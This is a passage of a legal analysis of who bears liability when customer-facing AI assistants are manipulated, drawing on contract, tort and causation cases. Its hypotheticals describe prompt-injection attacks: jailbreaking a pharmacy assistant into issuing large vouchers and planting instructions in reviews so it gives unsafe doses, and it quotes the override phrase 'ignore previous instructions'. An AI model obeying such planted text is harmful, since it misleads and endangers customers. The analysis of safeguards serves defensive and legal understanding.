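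The dealership valued the car at closer to $20,000, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. Giacomelli said he did not know he was talking to an AI. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it, and he accepted at once.

Publicity resolved the dispute without a court ruling, so the incident sets no legal precedent, but Giacomelli would have had a respectable claim. The offer was about a third too high, which is generous but not absurd. It matched his loan balance to the cent, but a seller could easily take that as an offer to pay off the loan. The dealership's better argument would have been that there was no final agreement until it had inspected the car. The exact price might also have been in dispute. A reader's comment on The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot* mentions a counter-offer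 of $28,000 that the chatbot said "sounds reasonable", and a counter-offer normally ends the original offer.

### Whose knowledge counts when machines contract

The mistake rule is harder to apply when no human on either side knew a contract was being made. *Quoine* is the leading case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it through software that worked with almost no human intervention. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs, which then could not read prices from other exchanges. Few orders remained on the platform. Quoine's system flagged two other customers as being at risk of not repaying their loans and automatically bought the currency Ether for them at the best price available.

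B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set that price of 10 bitcoin per Ether as a fallback, so that the software could keep running if the market was empty. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 Ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other side had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the court rejected this by a majority of four judges. Because both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. They asked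 whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 against the unexpected, and he learned of the breakdown only after the trades. The majority refused to consider what the parties would have said had they met on a trading floor just before the deal. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented.

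In the pharmacy example only one side is a machine, so a court can look at what the attacker knew. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a term. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as actual knowledge, and a court may find knowledge if it thinks the party was probably aware of the error. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside if a party merely ought to have known of the mistake but behaved unconscionably, though the Singapore Court of Appeal noted that English authorities tend to doubt this second power. A court would have little need for it against the attacker, because he actually knew of the mistake.

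The attacker does have one argument from *Quoine*. A mistake about a term of a contract can make the contract void, but a mistaken assumption about the surrounding circumstances generally cannot. The majority thought the other customers had been mistaken only in assuming that the platform would work properly. The attacker could argue that the pharmacy, which knew its assistant could issue vouchers, was likewise mistaken only in assuming that nobody would jailbreak it.

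The argument is unlikely to succeed. In *Quoine* both programs worked as intended, whereas the pharmacy had specifically restricted the discounts its assistant could grant. The amount of the voucher is also a term, like the price of the hare skins. And B2C2 had done nothing to cause the breakdown from which it profited, while the attacker caused the error he wants to rely on.

The programmer's state of mind could still matter if the attacker uses software to bargain. The majority's test covers a person who builds a shopping agent to find weak chatbots and extract discounts from them, because he designed it to exploit mistakes, even if he never learns which shop it tricked. The test works less well for an honest user of a shopping agent. A language model can find a method that its user neither wrote nor expected, so the user may not have known of any trick.

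### Rules on electronic agents

Legislation on automated contracts mostly confirms that they can be valid and leaves the effect of manipulation to ordinary contract law. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. *Minnesota Statutes, Sec. 325L.14* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) reproduces Section 14 of the Act, under which an individual can form a contract with an "electronic agent" by freely taking a step that he "knows or has reason to know" will cause the agent to complete the transaction. California's nearly identical provision, available on FindLaw, would have applied at Watsonville.

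Despite the name, an electronic agent does not need authority in the way a human agent does. The section removes the objection that no human reviewed the deal. But its third paragraph leaves the terms of the contract to the applicable substantive law, so a dealership could still argue that the offer was not serious or that the user knew of a mistake.

According to the Act's official comment, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, the business's intention lies in "the programing and use of the machine". The comment's examples are systems that reorder stock when supplies run low, whose programming shows what the owner wanted. The comment does not clearly favour either side in the pharmacy case. The pharmacy's programming shows that it did not want to give $800 vouchers, but its use of the assistant shows customers that it wanted to deal with them through a machine. Customers who cannot see the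 programming should be able to rely on the pharmacy's use of the assistant.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), published by the United Nations commission on international trade law, has a more specific rule, but it takes effect only where a country enacts it. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the other party from relying on an action, but only if the business using the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the business did not expect it.

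The attacker clearly had that knowledge, but the pharmacy could have trouble meeting the first condition. Since Watsonville, businesses have had good reason to expect that customers will try to talk chatbots into absurd discounts. If a court held that the pharmacy should have expected this, the attacker could, strangely, escape article 8 because his trick was well known. The pharmacy could answer that it expected attempts in general but not this voucher, or rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which article 8 expressly preserves.

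UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law says that article 8 also covers outputs affected by third-party interference. Suppose an attacker plants text in a review that makes the pharmacy's assistant offer every shopper 30% off. A shopper who accepts has no reason to suspect anything, so the second condition is not met and article 8 does not release the pharmacy. If the planted text makes the assistant offer 95% off, she probably ought to realise that something has gone wrong.

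Businesses that regularly trade with each other through software can agree on their own rules for such errors. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides model terms they can use. Shoppers using a chatbot seldom negotiate such rules.

### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has ruled on a chatbot's promise of money. In 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, and its answer described a nonexistent campus of a real university. When he challenged this, the app repeated the claim, then said he would receive 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app.

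The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a note by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025 and cites the court's announcement of 29 December. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG places it in January 2026.

According to CTILS, the court gave several reasons why the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal subject in China, so it cannot make a binding declaration of its own. The app was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the company had used it as a programmed tool to express an intention to pay compensation. The user also could not reasonably rely on the promise, because such systems are unpredictable. His separate claim over the false information failed partly because he suffered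 no actual harm. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the false campus information did not affect any of his later decisions.

The ruling would help the pharmacy against the attacker, but it does not show that customer-service promises never bind. The app was a general-purpose assistant, and its operator had not deployed it to settle claims or sell anything. But a shop that lets its assistant issue vouchers uses it to express an intention to grant discounts, at least within limits. The UNCITRAL rule leads to the same distinction, because it attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". The user in Hangzhou also seems to have argued with the app rather than jailbroken it, so the court did not have to consider manipulation.

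### The voucher's buyer

In variant C the attacker sells his $800 voucher for $600 to a buyer who knows nothing of the jailbreak. The buyer's innocence does not automatically give him a better right than the attacker had.

If the voucher records a promise to the attacker, selling it assigns the attacker's contractual right to the buyer. In England, the Law of Property Act 1925 makes an assignment "subject to equities", meaning that the business can normally use the defences it had against the attacker against the buyer too. The American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* contains a similar rule. Because the attacker could not have enforced the voucher, the buyer cannot either, and he has to recover his $600 from the attacker.

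The law protects innocent buyers of goods better than innocent buyers of vouchers. If the attacker spends the voucher on $800 of vitamins and resells them, an innocent buyer may be able to keep them. Under both the English Sale of Goods Act 1979 and the American Uniform Commercial Code, a person whose title is merely voidable can pass good title to someone who buys in good faith. In England, the buyer gets no title under this rule if the first sale was void for mistake, because the attacker never had any title to pass. These rules do not generally cover vouchers. Special rules protect innocent holders of cheques and some other payment documents, but an ordinary shop voucher is unlikely to qualify.

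The buyer has a stronger case if the pharmacy also made a promise to him. A voucher payable to "the bearer" could be read as an offer to anyone who presents it, and the buyer could then argue that the pharmacy must prove that he himself knew of the mistake. If he checked the code on the pharmacy's website before paying and the site showed it as valid, a court might prevent the pharmacy from later denying that it was, under the doctrine of estoppel.

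The buyer's position is strongest after he has used the voucher. If the checkout accepts the code and confirms his order, the pharmacy has made a new contract with him at the discounted price. A passage in *Quoine* supports him. The majority considered a person who accepts a bad price because someone outside the deal lied to him, and saw no ground for undoing the contract if the other party neither knew of the lie nor took part in it. Here the attacker deceived the pharmacy, and the buyer is innocent. The passage was not necessary to the decision, and the pharmacy would answer that the discount still depends on a worthless voucher. But its case is much weaker than if it had rejected the code at the checkout.

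All of this assumes that the buyer was innocent. A buyer who pays $600 for an $800 voucher may think he has found an ordinary bargain, but one who pays a stranger online $50 for the same voucher has reason to ask where it came from. A court could treat a deliberate failure to ask as knowledge.

### Statements relayed to someone outside the conversation

A person without a contractual right may still have lost money by trusting what the assistant said. Suppose the attacker sends the buyer a screenshot of the assistant stating that the voucher is genuine and transferable. The buyer pays $600, and the pharmacy later refuses the code. The buyer could try to sue the pharmacy for negligent misrepresentation. The passenger in *Moffatt* won on this ground, but he had read the chatbot's answer himself.

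Courts limit who may sue over a careless statement because statements spread easily. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A chat transcript is far easier to copy and forward than the accountant's certificate in that case.

Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many American courts follow, covers people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business. For purely financial loss, it protects only the person or limited group that the supplier intends to guide or knows the recipient intends to guide. The claimant must have justifiably relied on the information, and the loss must come from the kind of transaction it was meant to influence or a substantially similar one.

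English law starts from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client was creditworthy, so its bank asked the client's bank and passed on the favourable answer. The agency lost more than £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords held that a speaker who assumed responsibility for a statement could owe a duty of care. The agency's claim failed only because the client's bank had given its answer "without responsibility", which raises the question of how far disclaimers in chat terms protect a business. The agency had received the statement through its own bank, so a third party's claim does not fail merely because the statement was relayed.

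*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) set the limits more precisely. Caparo bought shares in a company and then took it over, relying on accounts that the auditors had approved. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, since they had prepared their report so that shareholders could supervise the company, not to guide investors. A speaker normally owes a duty only if the speaker knows that the statement will reach the claimant, individually or as a member of an identifiable group, in connection with a particular kind of transaction. The speaker must also know that the claimant is likely to rely on it without making independent enquiries.

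The voucher buyer's claim would probably fail under both the American and English rules. The pharmacy offers its assistant to help customers shop, not to reassure people who buy vouchers from strangers. He could also have checked the code with the pharmacy instead of trusting a screenshot that the seller might have forged. Even if he established a duty, Freshfields notes that a court may reduce damages if the claimant contributed to the loss.

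An outsider has a better chance if the conversation itself identifies him. Suppose an honest customer tells an insurer's assistant that her father is about to buy a travel policy and that she will forward him its answer about his heart condition. A human employee would then know who was going to rely on the answer and for what. The chatbot's log contains the same information, but perhaps no human ever reads it. Misrepresentation law traditionally depends on human intention and agency, as Young points out in *When chatbots mislead*, and it is unsettled whether text in a chat log counts as the company's knowledge. A court could apply *Quoine* by analogy and look at what the service's designers expected. A button for sharing answers with relatives would be good evidence that they expected outsiders to rely on the answers.

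These limits apply to financial loss, but the flatmate in variant A suffered a bodily injury. Section 311 of the same Restatement covers careless information that leads to physical harm, and it can protect people who never received the information themselves. But it requires that the person who did receive it acted in reasonable reliance on it. The assistant gave the attacker an unsafe dose figure, which the attacker did not believe. Only the flatmate relied on the figure, and he got it from the attacker, so section 311 does not fit his case easily. It fits variant B much better, since the shopper received the false figure from the pharmacy's assistant and relied on it.

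## What care the business must take against manipulation

An injured person can also sue the business for carelessly running an assistant that others could manipulate, whether or not the assistant's words count as the business's own. In the pharmacy example, the claim depends mainly on whether the pharmacy had a duty to protect the injured woman from people like the attacker, and whether its precautions fell short of reasonable care.

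### The duty to guard against someone else's wrongdoing

Common-law courts do not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. Section 302B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers the main exceptions. A person can be negligent if he realises, or should realise, that his conduct creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will cause harm, even by committing a crime. *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling about stolen data, quotes the official comment, which describes two situations where this can apply. Either the defendant has a special responsibility for the victim, as an employer has for employees, or the defendant's own act has exposed the victim to a "recognizable high degree of risk". One of the comment's examples is a defendant who controls property that offers a "peculiar temptation or opportunity" for harmful interference. An assistant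 that reads whatever strangers write in reviews fits that description fairly well, although the drafters wrote it in 1965.

The *Restatement (Third)*, in its volume on physical and emotional harm, starts from a broader duty. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care. Under section 37, someone whose conduct has not created such a risk owes no duty unless one of several exceptions applies. Section 19 adds that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, another person's misconduct. If a court applied all three sections to variant B, the pharmacy would owe the shopper a duty because it set up the assistant that gave her the dose. A jury would then decide whether the pharmacy had done enough to stop people tampering with the answers.

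Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, argue that these sections recommend a rule that courts do not actually follow. In their view, judges hold a defendant responsible for enabling someone else's wrong only on limited grounds. They cite a 1999 federal appeals court decision that dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. That comparison would help the pharmacy, but the manufacturer no longer controlled the fertiliser it had sold, whereas the pharmacy runs its assistant every day and can change it or switch it off.

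Stapleton (2009), a tort scholar, points out that the *Restatement (Third)* never defines what it means to "create a risk", although the duty depends on it. In variant B the pharmacy plainly created one, because it connected the assistant to the reviews and invited shoppers to ask it questions. Variant A is harder because the attacker could have typed a false dose and sent it to his flatmate without using any chatbot. The assistant only made the lie more believable, by giving the attacker a genuine answer from a pharmacy's website. A court might think that enough, but the flatmate would have to prove that he would not have trusted the attacker's word alone.

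English law starts from a similar rule. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to a disused cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable, since it did not know that vandals had been lighting fires in the building and had no other reason to expect a fire. Lord Goff accepted that a defendant may be liable if he creates a source of danger and can foresee that others will interfere with it. A pharmacy that has read the public warnings about prompt injection is in a worse position than the cinema's owner.

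### Purely financial loss

A duty of care is harder to establish if the victim has lost only money. Farnsworth (2016), who drafted the American Law Institute's Restatement on economic harm, explains the Institute's approach in *The Economic Loss Rule*. Everyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a general duty of care, but a duty to avoid causing financial loss exists only if a court finds a particular reason for it. Farnsworth does not think there should be a presumption against such duties in new cases, though courts have so far recognised only a few.

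He rejects the idea that financial loss matters less than physical injury, since losing one's savings can be worse than a minor injury. He gives two better reasons for treating them differently. People usually lose money in transactions, where they can protect themselves in advance by contract or insurance, while accident victims rarely can. Financial losses also spread much further. If a careless truck driver destroys a bridge, every restaurant on the far side loses customers, and a court that allowed all their claims could make one mistake ruinously expensive.

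Both reasons count against the voucher's buyer in variant C. He chose to deal with the seller and could have checked the code first. If the attacker published his method and hundreds of people sold fraudulent vouchers, the pharmacy could face claims from buyers all over the country whom it had never dealt with. A court would probably not let them sue merely because the pharmacy's security was poor.

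### The data-breach cases

The closest American rulings on outside attackers concern stolen data. In *Dittman*, thieves took the names, birth dates, social security numbers and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a medical centre in Pittsburgh. The stolen data was used to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had required them to hand over the information and then stored it on an internet-accessible system without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication. The trial court dismissed their negligence claim because it feared hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits and thought there was no generally accepted standard for protecting data. An intermediate appeals court agreed.

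The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed. It applied the existing rule that anyone who takes a positive step must use reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk. UPMC had taken such a step by collecting and storing the data. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty, because weak security had created the risk of such a theft. The employees could sue even though they had lost only money, because UPMC's duty existed independently of any contract. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

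The Eleventh Circuit's *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023) is similar, but the duty is narrower. Criminals attacked an airport retailer's computers and obtained current and former employees' social security numbers. Applying Georgia law, the judges thought a company of that size could have foreseen an attack because of industry warnings and published advice on prevention. But Georgia recognises no duty "to all the world", and they considered it significant that the employer and its workers "were not strangers". They also warned that the claim might have more trouble at the next stage. Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals found a duty in a case over a urology practice's loss of data on more than 79,000 patients and employees. CLM, a professional association for people who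 handle insurance claims, reports that the court found *Ramirez* persuasive.

Other states disagree. In *Eldred v. Oregon Anesthesiology Group* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2026), hackers had taken data on at least 750,000 patients from a medical group's servers. One patient, whose debit account was later used for fraudulent purchases, sued in negligence. The court dismissed his claim because foreseeability alone does not justify recovery of purely financial loss, and allowing recovery without some further limit would risk "unbounded litigation". A defence-side post on LexBlog reaches the same result for Illinois, on the ground that the state has no freestanding common-law duty to safeguard another person's data.

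These cases would apply almost directly if the attacker got the pharmacy's assistant to reveal other customers' addresses or prescriptions. Whether those customers could recover their financial losses would depend heavily on the state. The Oregon ruling is less of an obstacle for the shopper in variant B, because that court treats injury to a person as one of the factors that limit litigation. She was also the pharmacy's customer, which would help her under the Georgia cases. The flatmate has a bodily injury too, but he is a stranger to the pharmacy, so a court that followed *Ramirez* closely might hold that it owed him no duty.

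The analogy is weaker on the question of care. UPMC's employees could name well-known measures that it had allegedly omitted, but it is harder to say what a careful business would have done to protect a language model from manipulation. David C contrasts such manipulation with an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending their own commands and the user's text to the database separately, but they have no equivalent for a language model.

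### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

American courts often approach that question with the Hand formula, which comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the same three primary factors but does not require multiplying them.

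Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a manipulated answer will cause one $1,000,000 injury. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. The pharmacy could spend $50,000 a year on a safeguard that removes 80% of that risk, then another $150,000 a year on a second safeguard that halves what remains.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Loss avoided | Required? |
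|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | Yes |
| Second, added to the first | $150,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | No |

The cost of each safeguard has to be compared with the loss that safeguard would prevent. Otherwise the pharmacy could justify buying neither by presenting the two as a package that costs $200,000 and prevents only $180,000 of harm. The loss includes harm to everyone the pharmacy puts at risk, even harm it might never have to pay for.

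On these figures, the shopper loses her negligence claim if the pharmacy buys the first safeguard and an attack succeeds anyway. If the pharmacy buys neither safeguard, it has been careless, but she must still prove that the first one would have protected her. Because that safeguard stops 80% of the expected harm, she can probably show that it would more likely than not have stopped this attack. She would have more difficulty with a safeguard that costs $10,000 and removes 40% of the risk. Under the formula, the pharmacy should buy it because it prevents $80,000 of expected loss. But the 40% figure alone would not show that the safeguard would probably have protected her, so she would need evidence about the particular attack.

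A real court will not have numbers this exact. If the yearly chance of injury were 2%, the first safeguard would prevent only $16,000 of expected loss, and the pharmacy would not need it. There is little past data for estimating that probability, so each side's experts will probably argue mostly about how likely an attack was and how well the safeguard would have worked.

### What a careful business could show

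Strict limits on what the assistant can do are probably the best evidence of care. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, which follow fixed rules whatever the model produces. If the pharmacy's checkout rejects any voucher above $10, an attacker who talks the assistant into promising $800 still gets nothing. David C also passes on the rule that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has. A stranger who writes a review has no authority to advise customers about medicine, so under this rule an assistant that has just read his review should not give out doses.

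Human approval serves the same purpose where a fixed limit would be too crude. Bush and Gray advise businesses not to let AI finalise any consequential decision without human review. The pharmacy could have an employee approve unusual refunds and a pharmacist answer questions about doses. But an employee who approves several hundred requests an hour is not reviewing them, and a claimant's lawyer would ask for the approval rate.

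Testing before launch also matters, although it cannot be complete. Millendorf (2026), in *Prompt Injection*, notes that a language model accepts almost any wording, so a tester could try a practically endless range of attacks. He advises businesses to test the model in the setting where they will use it. The model provider's test results would help the pharmacy only a little, because they would not show what happens when the assistant reads a review that contains instructions. If the pharmacy's testers planted such reviews and recorded the answers, their report would be much better evidence. But if the attack worked in those tests and the pharmacy launched anyway, the report would be the claimant's best document.

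According to David C, blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little to prevent manipulation, since attackers can reword them endlessly. He also warns against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a pharmacy bought one and did nothing else, relying on the seller's promise could count as carelessness.

Logs help detect attacks and prove afterwards what happened. An attacker usually needs several attempts, so David C suggests recording the model's inputs and outputs and looking for failed actions, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Without logs, the pharmacy would struggle to show that anyone had planted text, and the shopper would struggle to prove which safeguard would have helped her.

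The speed of repair matters most to later victims. If the pharmacy learns on Monday that its assistant is giving an unsafe dose and leaves it running until Friday, a shopper who takes that dose on Thursday has a very strong claim. Whether the first victim can use a later repair as evidence depends on the country. The Hamm court counted the ease of Aesthetify's fix against the company. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a claimant from using repairs made after her injury to prove negligence, because businesses might otherwise hesitate to make them. She can still use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the pharmacy denies it.

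### Official guidance and its legal weight

The published guidance mostly agrees on what to do. Rescorla summarises current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. David C's December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre links its advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard on baseline security for AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to language-model applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, and its companion document on generative AI discusses both direct and indirect prompt injection.

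None of these documents binds the pharmacy. The NIST framework is voluntary, but Bush and Gray report that regulators and cyber insurers increasingly treat it as the baseline for reasonable governance of AI. In a negligence case, such guidance would mainly serve as evidence. A claimant can use it to show that the pharmacy should have known of the danger, much as the employees in *Ramirez* used industry warnings, and that an affordable precaution existed. The date of the attack matters because a business attacked in 2026 can hardly deny that it should have known about prompt injection, whereas one attacked in early 2023 might have been able to.

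Even binding rules may not create a duty where the common law has none. The patient in *Eldred* relied on federal and Oregon data security laws. The Oregon Court of Appeals followed an earlier ruling that such laws set standards of conduct but do not by themselves allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss. Voluntary guidance has less legal force than these laws, so it would do little for the voucher's buyer. It would help the shopper more, because the shopper has a bodily injury and mainly needs to prove a lack of care.

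The pharmacy could follow the guidance and still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. The guidance is also general. The NIST framework recommends that an organisation identify and manage its risks, but it does not settle whether a pharmacy's assistant should read customer reviews. Proof of compliance would therefore not rebut the shopper's complaint that this pharmacy's assistant read them.

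### The argument over a flaw without a cure

David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and both sides could rely on this. The shopper would argue that her injury was foreseeable because the pharmacy knew its assistant could be manipulated into harming customers and deployed it anyway. The pharmacy would argue that if no safeguard can stop manipulation, it did not cause her injury by failing to install one.

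The intermediate court in *Dittman* accepted a version of the pharmacy's argument. It saw no need to make employers pay for more security when there was "no true way to prevent data breaches altogether". Judge Musmanno replied in dissent that a duty of care does not have to prevent all harm. The Supreme Court later reversed the majority without ruling on this point, but Musmanno was surely right. A car maker that left out seat belts could not defend itself by saying that they do not save everyone.

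The pharmacy also overlooks the limits it can set outside the model. If ordinary software had let the assistant show only doses copied from the approved leaflet, the text in the review could not have changed the dose the shopper saw. If the pharmacy used a model that was easier to jailbreak than the best performers in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a claimant may also ask why and how much money it saved.

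Knowing of a risk does not by itself make a business liable, and the shopper's argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. Drivers know that even careful driving sometimes kills people, but they are not negligent just because they drive. The general warnings would not prove the pharmacy careless if it had limited what its assistant could do, tested it and watched the logs, and an attacker then found a method that no tester had thought of. Holding the pharmacy liable in that case would be strict liability, because it would not depend on whether the pharmacy had been careless.

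Her best reply is that the pharmacy should not have used the assistant for questions about doses. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model. The Hand formula can support this. Suppose the pharmacy has already bought the first safeguard and $40,000 of expected loss remains. If sending every question about doses to a pharmacist would cost $30,000 a year and remove nearly all of the remaining risk, reasonable care requires it. Shutting down the whole assistant might cost $500,000 a year in lost sales and extra staff, and the formula does not require that. Courts are also much more used to judging how a business conducts a lawful activity than whether it should conduct that activity at all.

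The pharmacy could answer that its assistant does some good even on risky subjects. A parent with a feverish child at midnight may have no pharmacist to ask, and might turn to a worse chatbot if this one refuses to answer. A court should count the loss of that benefit as part of the burden. But the pharmacy would need evidence of the loss, and a link to the approved leaflet would give the same parent the correct dose at almost no cost.

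## Whether the attacker's act relieves the others of liability

Suppose the shopper in variant B proves that the pharmacy was careless to let its assistant rely on unchecked reviews to answer questions about doses. The pharmacy can still argue that the attacker hurt her, and that its own carelessness merely gave him the opportunity. A court will first ask whether the carelessness was a factual cause of her injury. If it was, the court will ask whether the attacker's intervening act ends the pharmacy's responsibility. American and English judges approach the second question differently.

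### Factual cause

The pharmacy cannot avoid liability at this stage just by blaming the attacker, since both can be but-for causes, but it can do so if the shopper would have taken the same dose even if the pharmacy had been careful.

Experts can test whether the planted review caused the assistant's answer by putting the shopper's question to the same assistant many times, with and without the review. Suppose the assistant states the unsafe dose in 90 of 100 runs with the review and in 2 of 100 without it. The review then almost certainly explains the answer she received. If the figures were 90 and 85, the assistant would usually have stated the unsafe dose anyway. The attacker could then argue that he made no difference, and the pharmacy would face a claim over an ordinary error.

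The experiment works only on the version of the assistant that gave the answer. Model providers retire old versions, and a small change in the deployer's instructions can alter the results, so the shopper's lawyer should ask both companies early to preserve everything.

The but-for test gives an absurd result when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If two attackers independently plant the same dose in separate reviews, each can say that the shopper would have been hurt even without his review. Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third)* avoids this result by treating each sufficient cause as a factual cause.

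English courts sometimes relax the test in other ways. Mishcon de Reya note that the UK taskforce added an analysis of "material contribution" to its final statement. The idea comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker fell ill after inhaling dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it was to blame for contributed materially to the disease. This reasoning could help a patient who took too much medicine for a month, partly because of a manipulated chatbot and partly because of a misprinted leaflet.

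The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Workers with an asbestos cancer could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it, and the court let them sue any employer that had materially increased the risk. Later courts have kept this exception narrow. It is meant for gaps in scientific knowledge, so a shopper who merely lacks the chat logs probably could not use it.

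### Foreseeable crimes in American law

In older cases, American courts often excused a careless defendant if someone else deliberately caused the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway company spilled gasoline in a street and a man struck a match. The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that the company could be liable if he had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the company did not have to anticipate a crime.

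The *Restatement (Second)* replaced this with a foreseeability test. Under section 448, a deliberate wrong or crime is normally a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it. This does not apply if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that he might be creating such an opportunity and that someone might take it.

Under Section 449, another person's act, even a criminal one, does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is all or part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. Otherwise a duty to guard against such acts would be worthless, since a security guard who slept through a burglary could use the burglary as his defence.

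In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), the rule protected someone who had no part in the wrongdoing. Two teenagers with summer jobs at a school stole chemicals from an unsecured laboratory and dropped them out of a window into bushes. An eight-year-old boy found the chemicals, played with them and was burned. New York's highest court held that the theft did not excuse the school authorities, because the risk of theft was the reason they should have locked the chemicals away.

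Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third)* reaches similar results without a special rule for crimes. If an independent act is also a cause of the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. If the pharmacy is careless because its assistant repeats medical advice from strangers, a shopper harmed by taking a dose that an attacker planted in that advice suffers harm from that risk. But if a robber asks the assistant which branch stays open latest and then robs a customer there, the robbery is unrelated to the pharmacy's poor control over medical advice.

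Much depends on how precisely the pharmacy had to foresee the attack. A defendant can make nearly any event sound unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail, for example as a particular string of text in a particular review of cough syrup. Courts usually require only that the general kind of event was foreseeable, and planting text to manipulate chatbots is by now a well-known attack. In most American courts, the jury decides whether an event was foreseeable unless the answer is clear, so a shopper with a plausible argument has a good chance of getting a trial or a settlement.

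### Deliberate wrongdoing in English law

English judges are more reluctant to hold one person liable for what another chose to do. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a youth detention centre escaped at night from an island in Poole Harbour, allegedly while the three officers supervising them were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care because the officers had control over the boys and escape by boat was the obvious danger.

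Lord Reid wrote that another person's act breaks the chain of causation unless it was at least "very likely to happen". In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main and damaged a house so badly that the tenants left. Squatters then moved in and did further damage, but the Court of Appeal did not hold the council liable for it. Lord Justice Oliver suggested that if a defendant has no control over the wrongdoer, a court might sometimes require the wrongdoing to have been almost inevitable before holding the defendant liable. In *Smith v Littlewoods*, the owner of the disused cinema, who had no warning of the vandals' fires, was likewise not held liable for them.

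English law makes an exception when the defendant's task was to guard against the wrong that occurred. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief took jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. This is close to the rule in section 449, though the decorator had a contract with the householder.

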